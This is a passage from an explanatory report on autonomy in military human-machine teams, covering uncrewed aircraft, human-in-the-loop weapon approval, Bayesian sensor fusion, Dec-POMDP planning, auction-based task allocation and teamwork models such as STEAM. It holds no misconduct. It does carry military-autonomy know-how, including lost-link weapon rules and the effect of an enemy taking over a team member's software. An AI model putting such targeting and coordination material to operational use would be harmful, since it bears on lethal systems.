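# Autonomy in military teams of machines and people, and the capabilities it requires

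## What a military team of machines and people is

A military human-machine team is a group of people and machines that depend on each other's work to complete a shared mission. The machines may be aircraft, boats, ground vehicles or software. A machine in the team makes some decisions itself: it interprets its sensor data, plans its own actions, and decides when to send a teammate information or a question. A drone that a soldier steers by remote control is a tool rather than a member of such a team, because the soldier makes all the decisions.

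Armed forces want such teams partly because the number of robots has grown faster than people's ability to steer them. *What, Why and When?* (Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto, 2024), a study for the Swiss defence ministry, cites a 2023 estimate that Ukraine was losing over 10,000 drones a month. Operators who handle many machines become overloaded, and an enemy can jam the links on which remote control depends. Both problems are reasons to use machines that need less steering. But software built on artificial intelligence still fails in surprising ways, and an enemy can try to fool it, so commanders want people close by. Teaming is proposed as a way to use many machines while keeping people involved.

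### Autonomy belongs to a task

Automation performs the actions its designers wrote for it, in conditions they foresaw, as an autopilot does when it holds height and heading. Autonomy is a machine's ability to choose among courses of action for a given goal without step-by-step instruction. An aircraft ordered to watch a stretch of sea has some autonomy if it can choose its own route. The boundary between automation and autonomy is not sharp. *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), a report by the office of the U.S. Air Force's chief scientist, treats autonomy as "well-designed and highly capable automation" that can cope with more uncertainty, for longer, and with less contact with its operators.

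Much of the confusion about the word "autonomy" comes from its several uses. In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) distinguished the machine's relation to the person in charge, the machine's complexity, and the task it performs. A toaster and a landmine are both simple devices that run without a person once somebody has set them, and the landmine is a weapon only because of its task. They concluded that calling a machine autonomous is meaningless without naming the task. Their think tank, the Center for a New American Security, made the same point with the example of a car that stops, goes and changes lanes by itself while a person still chooses the destination (CNAS, 2015).

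A single uncrewed jet can also be more autonomous in some functions than in others. The U.S. Air Force divided any function into four parts: monitoring the situation, generating options, choosing one, and carrying it out. The jet may do all four alone when it navigates. For weapon release, it may gather the data and propose a target, leave the choice to a pilot, and fire once the pilot approves. Its autonomy also depends on conditions, since an aircraft that navigates by satellite signals may lose that ability when someone jams them.

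A crewed aircraft can be more autonomous than an uncrewed one for a particular task. Some F-16 fighters have a system that detects an impending crash into the ground, projects escape paths, takes the controls at the last possible instant, levels the aircraft, and returns control to the pilot. The Air Force classed this as full autonomy, although the pilot does nearly everything else. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, 2017) accordingly sorts autonomy by function, with separate headings for mobility, targeting, intelligence and interoperability.

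The vehicle's software has two layers. Flight control keeps the vehicle moving safely, while mission autonomy decides what it does, such as where to search, what to follow and when to turn back. In the briefing *DoD Autonomy Roadmap*, Bornstein (2015), the head of the Pentagon's autonomy research group, passed on advice from the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers, that the department should buy autonomy software separately from the vehicle that carries it.

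The person's role can be described separately for each task. A person is in the loop when the machine must wait for approval before it acts, and on the loop when the machine acts by itself while the person watches and can stop it. If nobody can intervene, people are out of the loop. In 2015, Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries with defensive weapons that have an on-the-loop mode, for attacks that arrive too quickly for a person to respond. If the radio link drops, a machine that needs approval does not act, while a supervised machine carries on and can no longer be stopped, unless its designers built in a fallback such as turning for home.

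### When a group is a team

Researchers on human teams define a team as people who each have a role, depend on one another, and interact and adapt to each other in pursuit of a common goal. The dependence matters as much as the goal. Ten aircraft that survey ten separate fields for the same client share a goal, but they are not a team in this sense because none of them depends on what the others are doing.

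Researchers dispute how far a machine can meet this standard, and two 2024 studies reach opposite conclusions about very similar equipment. Rickli and colleagues describe an operator who flies a drone with target-recognition software and passes the results to artillery. They say this is not a team because the operator and the machine share no understanding of the situation and do not pass tasks back and forth. Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming*, look for a feedback loop that changes the behaviour of both sides. Their example is an uncrewed aircraft that works within limits its operator sets and classifies targets by itself, and its output changes what the operator does next. They contrast it with an artillery piece, whose effects the operator can predict, and with full autonomy, where people and machine no longer depend on each other.

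The stricter standard requires shared mental models (each side's working picture of the task and of its partner), two-way communication, fluid tasks and trust. Rickli and colleagues found that even the "loyal wingman", an uncrewed jet that accompanies a crewed one, did not meet it, so applying this standard would leave little to study. A human-factors expert they interviewed also doubted that human teams are the right standard for machines. The looser standard could admit any device with informative output, even a radar, since that also changes its operator's decisions. A workable middle course is to require a common goal and mutual dependence, so that each member has to adjust when the other's work changes, and to treat shared understanding as a matter of degree. The operator-flown drone fails this test because the operator adjusts to its detections while the drone only follows the controls.

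In machine-to-human teaming, people and machines share information and divide work. In machine-to-machine teaming, machines do this among themselves without a person arranging each exchange. Sharing information is not new. According to CNAS (2021), SAGE, a Cold War air-defence computer network, could eventually send updates straight to the "shooters" with no person in between. Teaming adds the division of work. It is more complicated when it includes people because, as the U.S. Air Force explained, a pilot and a computer may receive different data and interpret even the same data differently. They must therefore exchange their interpretations and forecasts as well as the raw readings.

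A swarm is a group of machines that coordinate among themselves. A hundred drones, each flown by its own pilot, are not a swarm, and neither are a hundred drones following paths that one planner computed in advance. A good way to tell the difference is to remove a few machines. The remaining members of a swarm spread out to cover the gap, whereas with separately steered drones, somebody has to notice the gap and send a replacement. Bornstein listed this robustness to the loss and addition of members among the Pentagon's research goals.

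### Three capabilities, and what learning adds

Situation assessment means estimating what is present, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The U.S. Air Force used the same three levels for human awareness, which are perceiving the elements, comprehending them, and projecting them into the near future. For example, detecting a radar return is the first level, judging that it is probably a military aircraft is the second, and predicting that it will enter the guarded area in four minutes is the third.

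Orchestration means assigning and ordering the actions of several members over time. Some tasks must come before others, some need a sensor that only one member carries, and a plan that suits one aircraft may be poor for the group. Bornstein lists all of these as hard problems, along with planning under poor communications and against an intelligent adversary.

A cooperation decision is a member's choice to help, inform, consult or wait for a partner, or to act alone. Every option has a drawback. A message takes up radio capacity and a person's attention, a question takes time to answer, and saying nothing leaves the partner to guess.

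Engineers can write rules for all three by hand, or they can use training. A learned policy is a rule from observations to actions that comes out of training instead of a programmer's instructions. Learning adds something different in each case:

- In situation assessment, training often produces a classifier, which supplies a label and leaves the action to something else. It can pick up patterns too subtle to write down, but it needs a large stock of examples and may mislabel a contact unlike any of them.
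- In orchestration, a policy trained over many simulated missions can respond to combinations of events for which nobody wrote a rule. Engineers then have a harder time predicting what it will do.
- In cooperation, a policy can learn when a message is worth its cost. The lesson may hold only for the partners it trained with.

The Air Force also foresaw that machines that learn different lessons would stop behaving alike, and that operators and testers would have to keep up with each one. Learning is separate from autonomy. A system that follows fixed rules can take control of a jet, while a trained classifier may only put a label on a pilot's screen.

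### A patrol with an unreliable link

Suppose two uncrewed aircraft, A and B, and a pilot in a fighter guard a rectangle of sea. A watches the northern half, B watches the southern half, and the pilot stays some distance behind. The pilot is on the loop for routes and sensors and in the loop for weapons. A's radar picks up an unknown contact near the northern edge. Moments later, messages between A and the pilot begin to arrive late or not at all.

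With a good link, this would be a small problem because A would report, the pilot would choose and B would adjust. But the link is unreliable, so A cannot confirm that its report got through, and the pilot cannot tell whether A's silence means that nothing has changed or that the radio has failed. A may circle while it waits for an answer that the pilot has already sent. B may leave the south to help just as the pilot sends it north for the same purpose, leaving half the area unwatched.

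| Member | Must know | Must decide | Must tell the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Where the contact is and how certain that is; what A and B intend; how old their last messages are | Whether the contact matters; who investigates; whether to approve a weapon | The goal and any change to it; how close to go and how long to continue without contact; each approval or refusal |
| Aircraft A | The contact's track and possible identities; its own fuel and sensor state; whether the pilot's last order still fits | Whether to approach, follow from a distance or keep to its route; whether to ask first | The track with a degree of confidence; its intention before it leaves its half; anything it cannot do |
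| Aircraft B | What A intends; which part of the area has no watcher; whether A is silent or lost | Whether to stretch its route, relay A's messages to the pilot or stay put | The area it now covers; the messages it relays; any gap it cannot close |

The U.S. Air Force divided what a pilot and a machine must share into four categories: goals, the division of functions, decisions, and the progress of related tasks. Goals can diverge quickly. In the Air Force's example, a pilot wants to abort a landing while the automation continues it. In the patrol, the pilot may order A to withdraw, but A may miss the message and continue towards the contact.

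Weapons need a separate rule for lost links. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons, as the Air Force summarised it, required designers to ensure that if a semi-autonomous weapon system on an uncrewed vehicle lost its link, it would not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. The system could still search, and perhaps fly closer.

### Origins of the idea

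The vocabulary took shape in 2015. In March, Bornstein presented four research areas to industry: machine perception and reasoning, interaction between people and autonomous systems, "scalable teaming" of machines, and testing. The department's autonomy research budget for that fiscal year was $149 million. In June, the Air Force chief scientist's office described "flexible autonomy", in which control of a task or a whole vehicle passes between airman and machine as circumstances change. The office expected most or all Air Force operations to need both airmen and machines for the foreseeable future.

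Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, made "human-machine combat teaming" part of a strategy to restore the American technological lead over Russia and China. The examples were existing pairs such as the Army's Apache helicopter and Gray Eagle drone. *Autonomous Horizons* (Zacharias, Rogers and colleagues, 2019), the second volume of the Air Force study, recounts this and sets a more demanding goal, that a machine should be able to change its task and its method and serve as a subordinate, a peer or a supervisor. One of its scenarios mixes crewed aircraft with loyal wingmen in a strike on air defences. The collaborative combat aircraft (CCA), an uncrewed jet meant to fight alongside crewed fighters, has the most modest of the three roles, a subordinate under a pilot's command. Prototypes have since begun flight tests.

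### What each kind of evidence can establish

No single test can show whether such a team works. Bornstein warned that autonomous software has too many possible choices to check them all, and wanted evidence to build up from research through to operational trials. Zacharias and colleagues proposed a similar sequence, from wargames to quantitative simulation to prototypes.

Theory can prove what follows from stated assumptions, such as the best A and B could do given what each can see. Simulation can run the patrol thousands of times to compare policies, but only with the contacts and radio failures its programmers included. A laboratory experiment can isolate the effect of one feature on people's behaviour, though often in a simplified task. Flight and field trials establish that real equipment worked in the conditions of the day, but a few successes reveal little about rare failures. Evidence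 from war includes the effects of an enemy who adapts, but records are incomplete and belligerents have reasons to exaggerate. An accident inquiry can reconstruct in detail how people and automation failed together on one occasion, but it does not establish how often that happens.

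## Theory of assessing a situation and planning as a group

The patrol with an unreliable link faces two mathematical problems. Each member must estimate the situation from its own sensors and the messages it receives, and the members must then choose actions that fit together even though their estimates differ. Probability theory handles the estimation well, as long as the members keep track of where their evidence came from. Planning for the group is much harder, and working systems use plans that are good enough but not necessarily optimal.

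### From three levels of awareness to probabilities

The three levels of awareness that the U.S. Air Force uses (perceiving, comprehending and projecting) come from the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, who later wrote the first volume of *Autonomous Horizons* as the service's chief scientist. In *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, Endsley (1995) identified attention and working memory as critical limits on how well people take in and interpret information. A pilot studying one radar track may not notice another, and will forget some tracks if there are a dozen to remember.

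The machine counterpart is a probability distribution over states. A state describes everything that matters to the task, such as a contact's position, speed and identity. *Multi Sensor Data Fusion* (Durrant-Whyte, 2001), a set of course notes for robotics students at the University of Sydney, sets out the standard method. For each sensor, the designers specify the probability of each reading in each possible state. When a reading arrives, the machine uses Bayes' rule to update the distribution. It multiplies the earlier probability of each state by the probability of that reading in that state, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The new distribution is the starting point for the next reading, so the machine does not need to store earlier readings.

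One of Durrant-Whyte's examples has two sensors and three possibilities: a target of type 1, a target of type 2, or no target. One sensor detects targets well but cannot tell the types apart. The other distinguishes the types but often reports a target where there is none. If all three possibilities start out equally likely and the detecting sensor reports type 1 twice, the probabilities become 0.488, 0.488 and 0.024. A target is almost certainly present, but the two types are still equally likely. If the detecting sensor instead reports type 1 once and the other sensor then reports type 2, the probability of type 2 rises to 0.692. A simple vote would have produced a tie, but Bayes' rule weights each sensor's report by how well that sensor can distinguish the possibilities.

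The same arithmetic applies to position. Durrant-Whyte describes a sensor that measures direction accurately but distance very poorly. Repeated readings from one place narrow the target's position to a line, and further readings from there add little. A reading from a second place gives another line, and the target is where the two cross. Two aircraft some distance apart can therefore locate a target that neither could locate alone.

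Sensor readings correspond to Endsley's first level, and a model of how contacts move corresponds to her third, because it projects the distribution forward in time. The match is weaker at the second level. IEEE's overview *Situational Awareness* describes a picture of conditions relevant to the operator's goals, but a probability of 0.8 that a contact is hostile doesn't show whether the contact matters to this patrol. Designers have to supply that relevance separately by assigning scores to outcomes.

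### Counting one report twice

Suppose that before any report, the unknown contact is as likely to be hostile as harmless. A's radar then produces a reading that is four times likelier from a hostile aircraft than from a harmless one. Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds:

new odds = old odds × how many times likelier the reading is if the contact is hostile

The odds go from 1 to 1 to 4 to 1, which is a probability of 4/5, or 0.80.

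A sends this report to the pilot and also to B, and B relays it to the pilot. If the pilot's software treats the two messages as independent, it multiplies the odds by four again and arrives at 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94, even though nobody has observed anything new. If the team's rules allowed the pilot to treat a contact as hostile above 0.90, the relay alone would have raised the probability past that threshold.

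The figure of 0.94 would be correct if B had pointed its own radar at the contact and obtained an equally strong reading. The two readings must be independent given the truth, meaning that once we know what the contact is, knowing that A's radar erred must not help us predict whether B's did. Durrant-Whyte considers this a reasonable assumption for most sensors. It fails when two sources rely on a report from a third, and it would also fail if one decoy fooled two radars of the same design. Designers like the assumption because it saves them so much work. With ten sensors and three possible readings each, they need 30 probabilities for every state instead of one for each of the 59,049 combinations of readings.

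The simplest protection is to label every report with its source and time, so that the receiver can discard duplicates. This works when members forward raw reports. To save radio capacity, they may instead forward merged estimates, and the label on a merged estimate does not show how much each source contributed. For that case, Durrant-Whyte derives the general rule that the combined information equals the sum of the two members' information minus the information they have in common.

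Suppose B receives A's report and adds its own reading, which is twice as likely to come from a hostile aircraft as from one that isn't hostile. B's odds are now 8 to 1, and it sends them back to A, whose own odds are 4 to 1. Multiplying the two gives 32 to 1, or a probability of 0.97, but this counts A's original reading twice. A's software must therefore divide by 4, which gives 8 to 1, or 0.89, the correct figure for the two radar readings.

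To know what to divide by, each aircraft can keep a running record, called a channel filter, of the information that has passed over each radio link. This works if there is only one path between any two members, because anything they share must then have crossed the link that the record covers. In a network with loops, A's report can reach the pilot both directly and through B, and the record of the link between B and the pilot does not show that the pilot already has it. Durrant-Whyte concludes that members of such a network cannot in general work out from their own records what they have in common. He compares the effect to rumours, where a person hears one story from several friends and takes it as confirmed.

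An easy exception is a team in which every member has a direct link to every other and sends each new reading to all of them at once. Nobody needs to relay anything, and the members always share the same history. The patrol starts out this way. When the link between A and the pilot begins to fail, B's relay becomes useful, and when the link recovers, the team has a loop.

Engineers who cannot rule out loops can use a cautious method called covariance intersection, which gives the two estimates weights that add up to one instead of counting both in full. When the method is applied to odds, two estimates of 4 to 1 combine to 4 to 1, whether or not they are independent. The pilot's computer then correctly stays at 0.80 after the relayed report. However, it also stays at 0.80 when B has made an independent observation, even though that evidence would justify 0.94.

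Software must also allow for late messages. If it treats a 30-second-old position as current, it will misplace a contact flying at 250 metres per second by up to 7.5 kilometres. Durrant-Whyte's remedy is to run the estimate back to the time of the reading, add the reading, and run the result forward to the present.

### The standard model of a team with different views

A team with good estimates of its situation must still decide who should do what. The usual mathematical model for this decision is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, defined it through the following components.

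| Component | Meaning | In the patrol |
|---|---|---|
| States, S | All the situations that the model distinguishes, including a starting state | Positions of A, B and the contact; the contact's identity; fuel |
| Agents, 1 to m | The members that make decisions | The software on A and on B |
| Actions | What each agent can do at each step | Search, approach, follow, send a message |
| Transition probabilities, P(s′ \| s, a₁, …, aₘ) | The chance of each next state, given the current state and the actions of all agents | How likely the contact is to turn away if A approaches while B stays put |
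| Observations | What each agent may sense | A radar return, a message, silence |
| Observation probabilities, O(o₁, …, oₘ \| a₁, …, aₘ, s′) | The chance of each combination of observations, given the actions and the new state | How likely A is to detect the contact while B hears nothing |
| Reward, R(s, a₁, …, aₘ) | One score for the whole team at each step | Points for watched sea and identified contacts, less fuel |
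| Horizon, T | The number of steps | The length of the patrol |

A local policy is a rule that gives one agent an action for every sequence of observations it could have received so far. For example, A's policy might include following the contact at a distance after a radar return and then two steps of silence from the pilot. A joint policy is a set of local policies, one for each agent. A single planner can work out the whole set before take-off, but in flight each aircraft applies its own policy to its own observations. The aim is to find the joint policy with the highest expected total reward.

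The number of candidate policies grows very fast with the number of steps. Suppose an aircraft observes either a contact or nothing at each step, then chooses among three actions. Over three steps it can face 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 histories, and its policy needs an action for each. That makes 3¹⁴, or about 4.8 million, local policies, and about 23 trillion pairs of policies for two aircraft. A fourth step raises the number of pairs to roughly 4 × 10²⁸.

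A clever method might avoid checking most candidates, so a large number of them does not prove that a problem is hard. Bernstein and colleagues showed that no method can be efficient in every case. They asked whether some joint policy reaches a given total reward within a finite horizon shorter than the number of states. For two or more agents, this question is NEXP-complete. NEXP (nondeterministic exponential time) is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, and a complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class. NEXP provably contains problems that no algorithm can solve in polynomial time, the usual standard for efficiency, so the team problem must be one of them. In the worst case, an exact solution most likely takes doubly exponential time, where the exponent itself grows exponentially.

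The proof turns a tiling puzzle into a mission for two agents. The puzzle is to decide whether tiles of given types can fill a huge grid so that neighbouring tiles always match. In the mission, each agent sees one randomly chosen square and names a tile for it without knowing which square its partner has seen. The team loses a point if the two tiles break a rule. The agents can be sure of avoiding a loss only if their policies contain a complete solution to the puzzle. Because they share the same goal, the difficulty comes entirely from each agent seeing only its own square.

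The problem is easier for a single agent. Efficient algorithms exist if the agent can see the whole state, but if it sees only part of the state, the known exact methods take exponential time in the worst case. Aircraft that could share every observation instantly and without penalty would amount to a single agent with several sensors, which is one reason commanders value good data links. Ordinary communication can improve a team's performance, but in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, Goldman and Zilberstein (2011) found that it left the worst-case complexity unchanged in every class of problem they studied. Whether a particular message helps enough to justify sending it must be calculated separately.

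The result means that designers cannot build a general-purpose planner that finds the best joint policy for any team in reasonable time. Anyone who claims that a product plans "optimally" should state the restrictions that make this possible. The theorem concerns the worst case, and Goldman and Zilberstein identified easier classes of problems, some of which their algorithms solve in polynomial time. They looked in particular at problems in which no agent's actions affect what happens to another agent or what it observes. This roughly describes two aircraft surveying separate areas, but not two aircraft chasing the same contact.

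Another approach is to accept a policy that may not be the best. Koops, Junges and Jansen (2024) did this in *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A\** to plan over longer horizons. Each agent remembers only its recent observations and groups similar memories together. With two possible observations and a memory of two steps, an aircraft has four memories to plan for at each later step, however long the patrol lasts. They also calculated an upper limit on any policy's score by supposing that the agents learn the true state at regular intervals. No real team can do better than a team with this extra information, so the designer can see from the gap between the limit and the policy's score how far the policy could be from the best one. Training a policy in simulation is another way to get a usable joint policy without solving the problem exactly.

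### Task hierarchies and replanning

Most practical planners avoid the full problem by dividing it. In a task hierarchy, the top level decides only which aircraft takes which task, such as watching the northern post. Each aircraft then plans its own route, and flight control moves the rudder and throttle. With two aircraft and two posts, the top level compares two assignments instead of trillions of policies.

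The division excludes some good plans. If each post belongs to only one aircraft, the top level never generates a plan that sends both aircraft to take bearings on the same contact from different sides, even if their sensors measure only direction and this is the only way to locate the contact. The designers can add such a joint task, but they have to think of it beforehand.

Replanning also saves work, because the system plans only for a likely course of events, whereas a full policy specifies an action for every possible sequence of observations. The system carries out the first few steps of its plan, updates its estimates and plans again. Because it plans for likely events, it may neglect precautions against less likely ones. For example, it may not keep an aircraft within radio range in case the link gets worse. Team members that replan at different times can also end up following different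 plans.

### Dividing tasks by auction

An auction lets aircraft divide tasks without a central planner. A widely used version is the consensus-based bundle algorithm of Choi, Brunet and How (2009), in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*. A bundle is the list of tasks that one aircraft has provisionally taken. The algorithm has no auctioneer, and it runs as follows:

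1. Each aircraft calculates how much every available task would add to the value of its own schedule. It passes over any task for which it knows of a higher bid, adds the best remaining task to its bundle, and repeats this until the bundle is full.
2. It sends its neighbours a list with the highest bid it knows of for each task, who made that bid, and how recent the information is.
3. It compares their lists with its own. If somebody has outbid it for a task, it gives up that task and every task it added afterwards, because it had valued the later tasks on the assumption that it would also do the lost one.
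4. The aircraft go back to bidding, and stop when no list changes any more.

Suppose each aircraft can take one post. The unknown contact is in the north. A group of small boats has entered the south, and A's radar can sort them out while B's cannot. The aircraft score the posts like this:

| | North post | South post |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft A | 8 | 6 |
| Aircraft B | 7 | 1 |

Both bid for the north, A with 8 and B with 7. After they exchange lists, B gives up the north and bids 1 for the south. A already has its one task, so the auction ends with a total of 9. The opposite assignment, with A in the south and B in the north, is worth 6 + 7 = 13. A would lose only 2 points by moving south, while B would gain 6 by moving north. The auction doesn't find this better assignment because each bid includes only the bidder's own gain and leaves out what its partner would lose.

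A central computer with the whole table could easily find the best assignment, even for hundreds of aircraft, if each took one task. The calculation becomes hard when aircraft take several tasks whose values depend on the order, because flying to one post changes the distance to the next. In other auctions, prices rise while bidders compete. A would leave the north once its price was more than 2 points above the south's, whereas B would stay until the difference reached 6, so a price auction would find the assignment worth 13, but it would need more messages. The pilot could also place A in the south by bidding on its behalf. Guillet, Grand and Lesire extended the bundle algorithm so that one member, including a human operator, can bid on behalf of another, but they tested this only on simulated robots.

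Choi and colleagues proved that the bundle algorithm reaches a conflict-free assignment, in which no two aircraft hold the same task, and that its total value is at least half of the best possible. The 9 points in the example are 69 per cent of the best possible 13. When each aircraft takes one task, the factor of one half arises because each award can rule out at most two awards in the best plan, the one that gave the winner a different task and the one that gave this task to a different aircraft. Neither was worth more than the award that ruled it out, since the highest available bid always wins. The total can come very close to the limit of one half. If A valued the south at 7.9, and B valued the north at 7.9 and the south at 0, the auction would yield 8 out of a possible 15.8.

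These guarantees hold only if messages can travel between all the aircraft, directly or through others, while the auction runs. The number of rounds is then at most the number of tasks to be awarded times the number of radio hops across the network, which is two rounds for A and B. If the link between them is down, both fly north and nobody watches the south. The scores must also have diminishing marginal gain, which means that a task never becomes more valuable to an aircraft because it has taken on another. Taking bearings from two places breaks this condition when one bearing is nearly useless without the other.

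The guarantee of half the best value also requires all aircraft to score tasks from the same, accurate picture. They can avoid conflicting assignments without one, because they need to agree only on the bids and not on the reasons for them. Suppose B missed the message about the boats and therefore assumes that the south is worth only 1 to A. Without an auction, if each aircraft computed the best assignment from its own picture, A would fly south as part of the plan worth 13. B would calculate 8 + 1 = 9 for A in the north and B in the south, and 1 + 7 = 8 for the reverse, so it would fly south as well. The contact in the north would go unwatched, and the team would score 6. With the auction, both posts have an aircraft and the team scores 9. The auction thus avoids sending both aircraft to the same post when their pictures differ, although it gives up some value when the pictures agree.

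It does not correct the aircraft's pictures of the situation. Suppose the northern post is worth ten times the probability that the contact is hostile, minus one point for B because of its longer flight. At a probability of 0.80, this gives the earlier bids of 8 for A and 7 for B. If B counts A's report twice and arrives at 0.94, it bids 8.4 and wins the north. In the example this happens to help, because A then takes the south and the team reaches the total of 13 points that it would otherwise have missed. If the southern values were reversed, 1 for A and 6 for B, the same mistake would reduce the true total from 14 to 8. In both cases the aircraft would agree on who goes where.

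Reassigning tasks during a mission is also difficult because messages do not arrive in regular rounds. *Asynchronous Decentralized Task Allocation for Dynamic Environments* (Johnson, Ponda and colleagues, 2011) presents a version of the bundle algorithm for aircraft that communicate at irregular times. This version suits the patrol better because the others cannot wait for A's radio to work again.

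### What the proofs take for granted

All of these results hold within a given model. Bayes' rule gives the correct probability if the sensor figures are correct. The complexity theorem describes the difficulty of a problem whose states and rewards are known, and the auction theorem assumes that bids reflect real values. A military team has reason to doubt each of these assumptions.

The best joint policy depends on the chosen rewards, such as the score of 8 that a designer or commander gave the northern post. If the pilot cares most about a ship in the south, that policy may leave the ship exposed. The pilot may also change priorities during the patrol, and a plan computed for the old rewards may then no longer be optimal.

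The model may also be wrong in a way that more data cannot correct. A reading that was four times as likely from a hostile aircraft in peacetime tests may be only one and a half times as likely once an enemy has learned to imitate it, and the correct probability is then 0.60 instead of 0.80. Any possibility the designers left out has a probability of zero, and Bayes' rule keeps it at zero whatever the sensors detect.

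Jones and Dye (2016), in *4-D Common Operational Picture (COP) for Mission Assurance (4D COP)*, describe a series of planning workshops in which researchers at the Air Force Research Laboratory gave this problem a prominent place. Participants discussed "pick-up games", which are situations that arise suddenly, have unclear political or military importance at first, and require several parties to coordinate. In December 2014, 21 participants listed 76 research challenges and voted on which ones would help to solve others. By their votes, the most influential was a common formal way to represent situations, from raw sensor data up to their overall meaning. The project's sponsor, Steve Rogers, admitted that "we don't have a definition for what that means". Machine-to-machine teaming of crewed and uncrewed systems was among the goals that depended on progress on other challenges.

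The workshops collected opinions from people at the laboratory and the Air Force Institute of Technology but did not test any system. Only two people from a list of 15 came to a pilot session a year later, and the larger follow-up workshops had not taken place when the project ended. The vote still points to a gap in the theory, because a Dec-POMDP needs a list of states before planning can start, and nobody has that list in a pick-up game.

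Finally, the theorems assume honest and competent partners. If an enemy took over B's software, B could bid 100 for the northern post and then fly away. A would withdraw, and the assignment would be free of conflict, as the theorems guarantee, but the post would be empty. A broken sensor on B could have the same effect. Encryption and digital signatures can show that a bid came from B, but A needs other evidence to judge whether B can do what it has bid for.

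## Theory of when to cooperate, communicate or ask a person

An auction can settle who flies to which post, but the assignment soon goes out of date. Suppose the pilot, A and B have agreed to identify the unknown contact together, and B then sees it turn for home. If B just goes back to its own half, A will keep chasing a contact that no longer matters and the pilot will keep waiting for a report. B therefore has a reason to tell them, but a message uses the radio and may reveal where B is. Theories of teamwork describe members' obligations to each other, and decision theory offers a way to weigh these against the drawbacks of sending a message or asking a question.

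### What members of a team owe each other

Drivers in ordinary traffic coordinate through signs and signals without being a team, whereas drivers in a convoy share a goal. The computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque used this contrast to introduce their theory of joint intentions, which Tambe, in *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (1997), summarises. A team is jointly committed to a goal when three conditions hold:

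1. All members believe that they have not reached the goal yet.
2. All of them want to reach it.
3. Each keeps to the goal until they all know that it is achieved, impossible or no longer relevant. A member who discovers this alone must make it known to the others.

These beliefs must be mutual, meaning each member knows what the others believe, knows that the others also know this about their teammates, and so on.

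B may stop pursuing the contact as soon as it knows that the contact has left, but the third condition then requires it to inform A and the pilot. Members of a team plan their own actions on the assumption that the others are still pursuing the goal, so one who drops it silently lets the rest waste fuel or take risks for nothing. People can drop a private goal without telling anyone because nobody else has planned around it.

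Mutual belief is very hard to reach over an unreliable link. If A confirms B's message, A cannot tell whether the confirmation arrived. If B then confirms that it did, B cannot tell whether its own confirmation arrived. Tambe left this problem open, and his software only repeats a message when no answer comes in time.

The theory of SharedPlans, by Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus, also explains why members help each other. The members agree on a recipe, a set of steps that accomplishes the task. In a complete shared plan, some member or subgroup has its own plan for every step, and the others believe that it can succeed, though they may not know the details. The others also "intend that" it succeeds, which differs from an ordinary intention because it concerns a partner's actions. This intention commits them to actions that make the partner's success possible or easier, as long as those actions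 do not conflict with earlier commitments. B should therefore relay A's messages if it can, but B need not leave the south if it has already promised to watch that area.

Plans in a changing situation are usually partial. When nobody has taken on a necessary step, the team members still intend for somebody to do it, so one of them volunteers or asks another.

Under both theories, B reports that the contact has left. Joint intentions theory requires the report directly. Under SharedPlans, B has to work out that the team cannot start its next task until everyone knows this one is over. That reasoning can also show B which details the others need, such as the contact's last position and course.

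### STEAM and the simulated helicopters

Tambe turned these theories into software because hand-written coordination had failed. His team had built simulated attack helicopters for a military training system, in companies of up to eight. Each helicopter's pilot was a program with specific rules, for example that a scout reports to the others once it has looked over the battle position. The rules worked for two or three helicopters. As the companies and missions grew, they broke down in ways that nobody had foreseen. The paper lists nine examples, including these:

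- The commander broke off an engagement and flew home alone, leaving its company at the battle position.
- A scout crashed into a hillside, and the others waited indefinitely for its report.
- One helicopter processed its orders early and flew off while the rest stayed at base.
- One helicopter destroyed an enemy vehicle without telling the others, who then planned an unnecessary detour around it.
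- Every helicopter ran out of ammunition, yet the company did not conclude that its mission was over.

The programmers could have written a new rule for each failure, but only after it had occurred. Tambe instead gave all the pilots STEAM, a general model of teamwork with 283 rules. Its basic unit is the team operator, a plan that belongs to the whole team or a subteam. It normally starts only after the members have confirmed their commitment to it, and it ends only when a member has updated the team's record of what everybody knows. Ending an engagement therefore involves announcing it, so the commander can no longer leave without telling the team.

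STEAM also tracks how the roles in a plan combine. Some plans need every role, some need only one of several, and some roles depend on another, as when helicopters in formation follow a leader. If the leader crashes, the others look for a replacement. A candidate can take over only if its present role is not critical. It then announces the change and drops any duties that conflict with the new role. If no one can take over an essential role, the company gives up the mission and flies home. By this rule, B could replace A in the north only if the team could do without B in the south.

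In benchmark runs, the helicopters avoided almost all of the earlier failures, and STEAM had a remedy for each of the nine listed. A second simulation, with up to 16 transport and escort helicopters, needed no new coordination rules. A soccer simulation reused only 38 per cent of the rules, partly because the players often failed to detect that a teammate's pass had gone wrong. This is a serious limit for a real patrol, because a program can repair a team only after it detects that a role is vacant, and A's silence could mean a lost aircraft or a lost signal.

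### When a message is worth sending

Announcing the start and end of every team operator takes many messages, and in hostile airspace each one is a risk. STEAM therefore sends a message only if

τ × C_mt > C_c

Here τ (tau) is the probability that the others do not already know the fact, C_mt is the cost of miscoordination if they do not, and C_c is the cost of the message. A member who speaks is certain to incur C_c, while one who stays silent incurs C_mt with probability τ.

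Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that A has not noticed the contact leaving, and that a pointless chase would lose the team 20 points. If B stays silent, the expected loss is 0.3 × 20 = 6 points. B should send a message if doing so would lose the team only 2 points, but stay silent if transmitting would reveal its position and so lose 8.

This seems to break the promise to inform the others. Tambe replied that joint intentions require a commitment to reach mutual belief but don't specify how, so a member may rely on its partners seeing the same thing. That answer works when τ is close to zero, but at 0.3, B knowingly accepts a substantial chance that A will continue the chase. The rule therefore lets a member override its obligation to inform the others when the drawbacks of communicating are large enough.

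Sometimes the news itself is doubtful, and a false alarm would make the others abandon a useful task. STEAM then requires

δ × τ × C_mt > C_c + (1 − δ) × C_n

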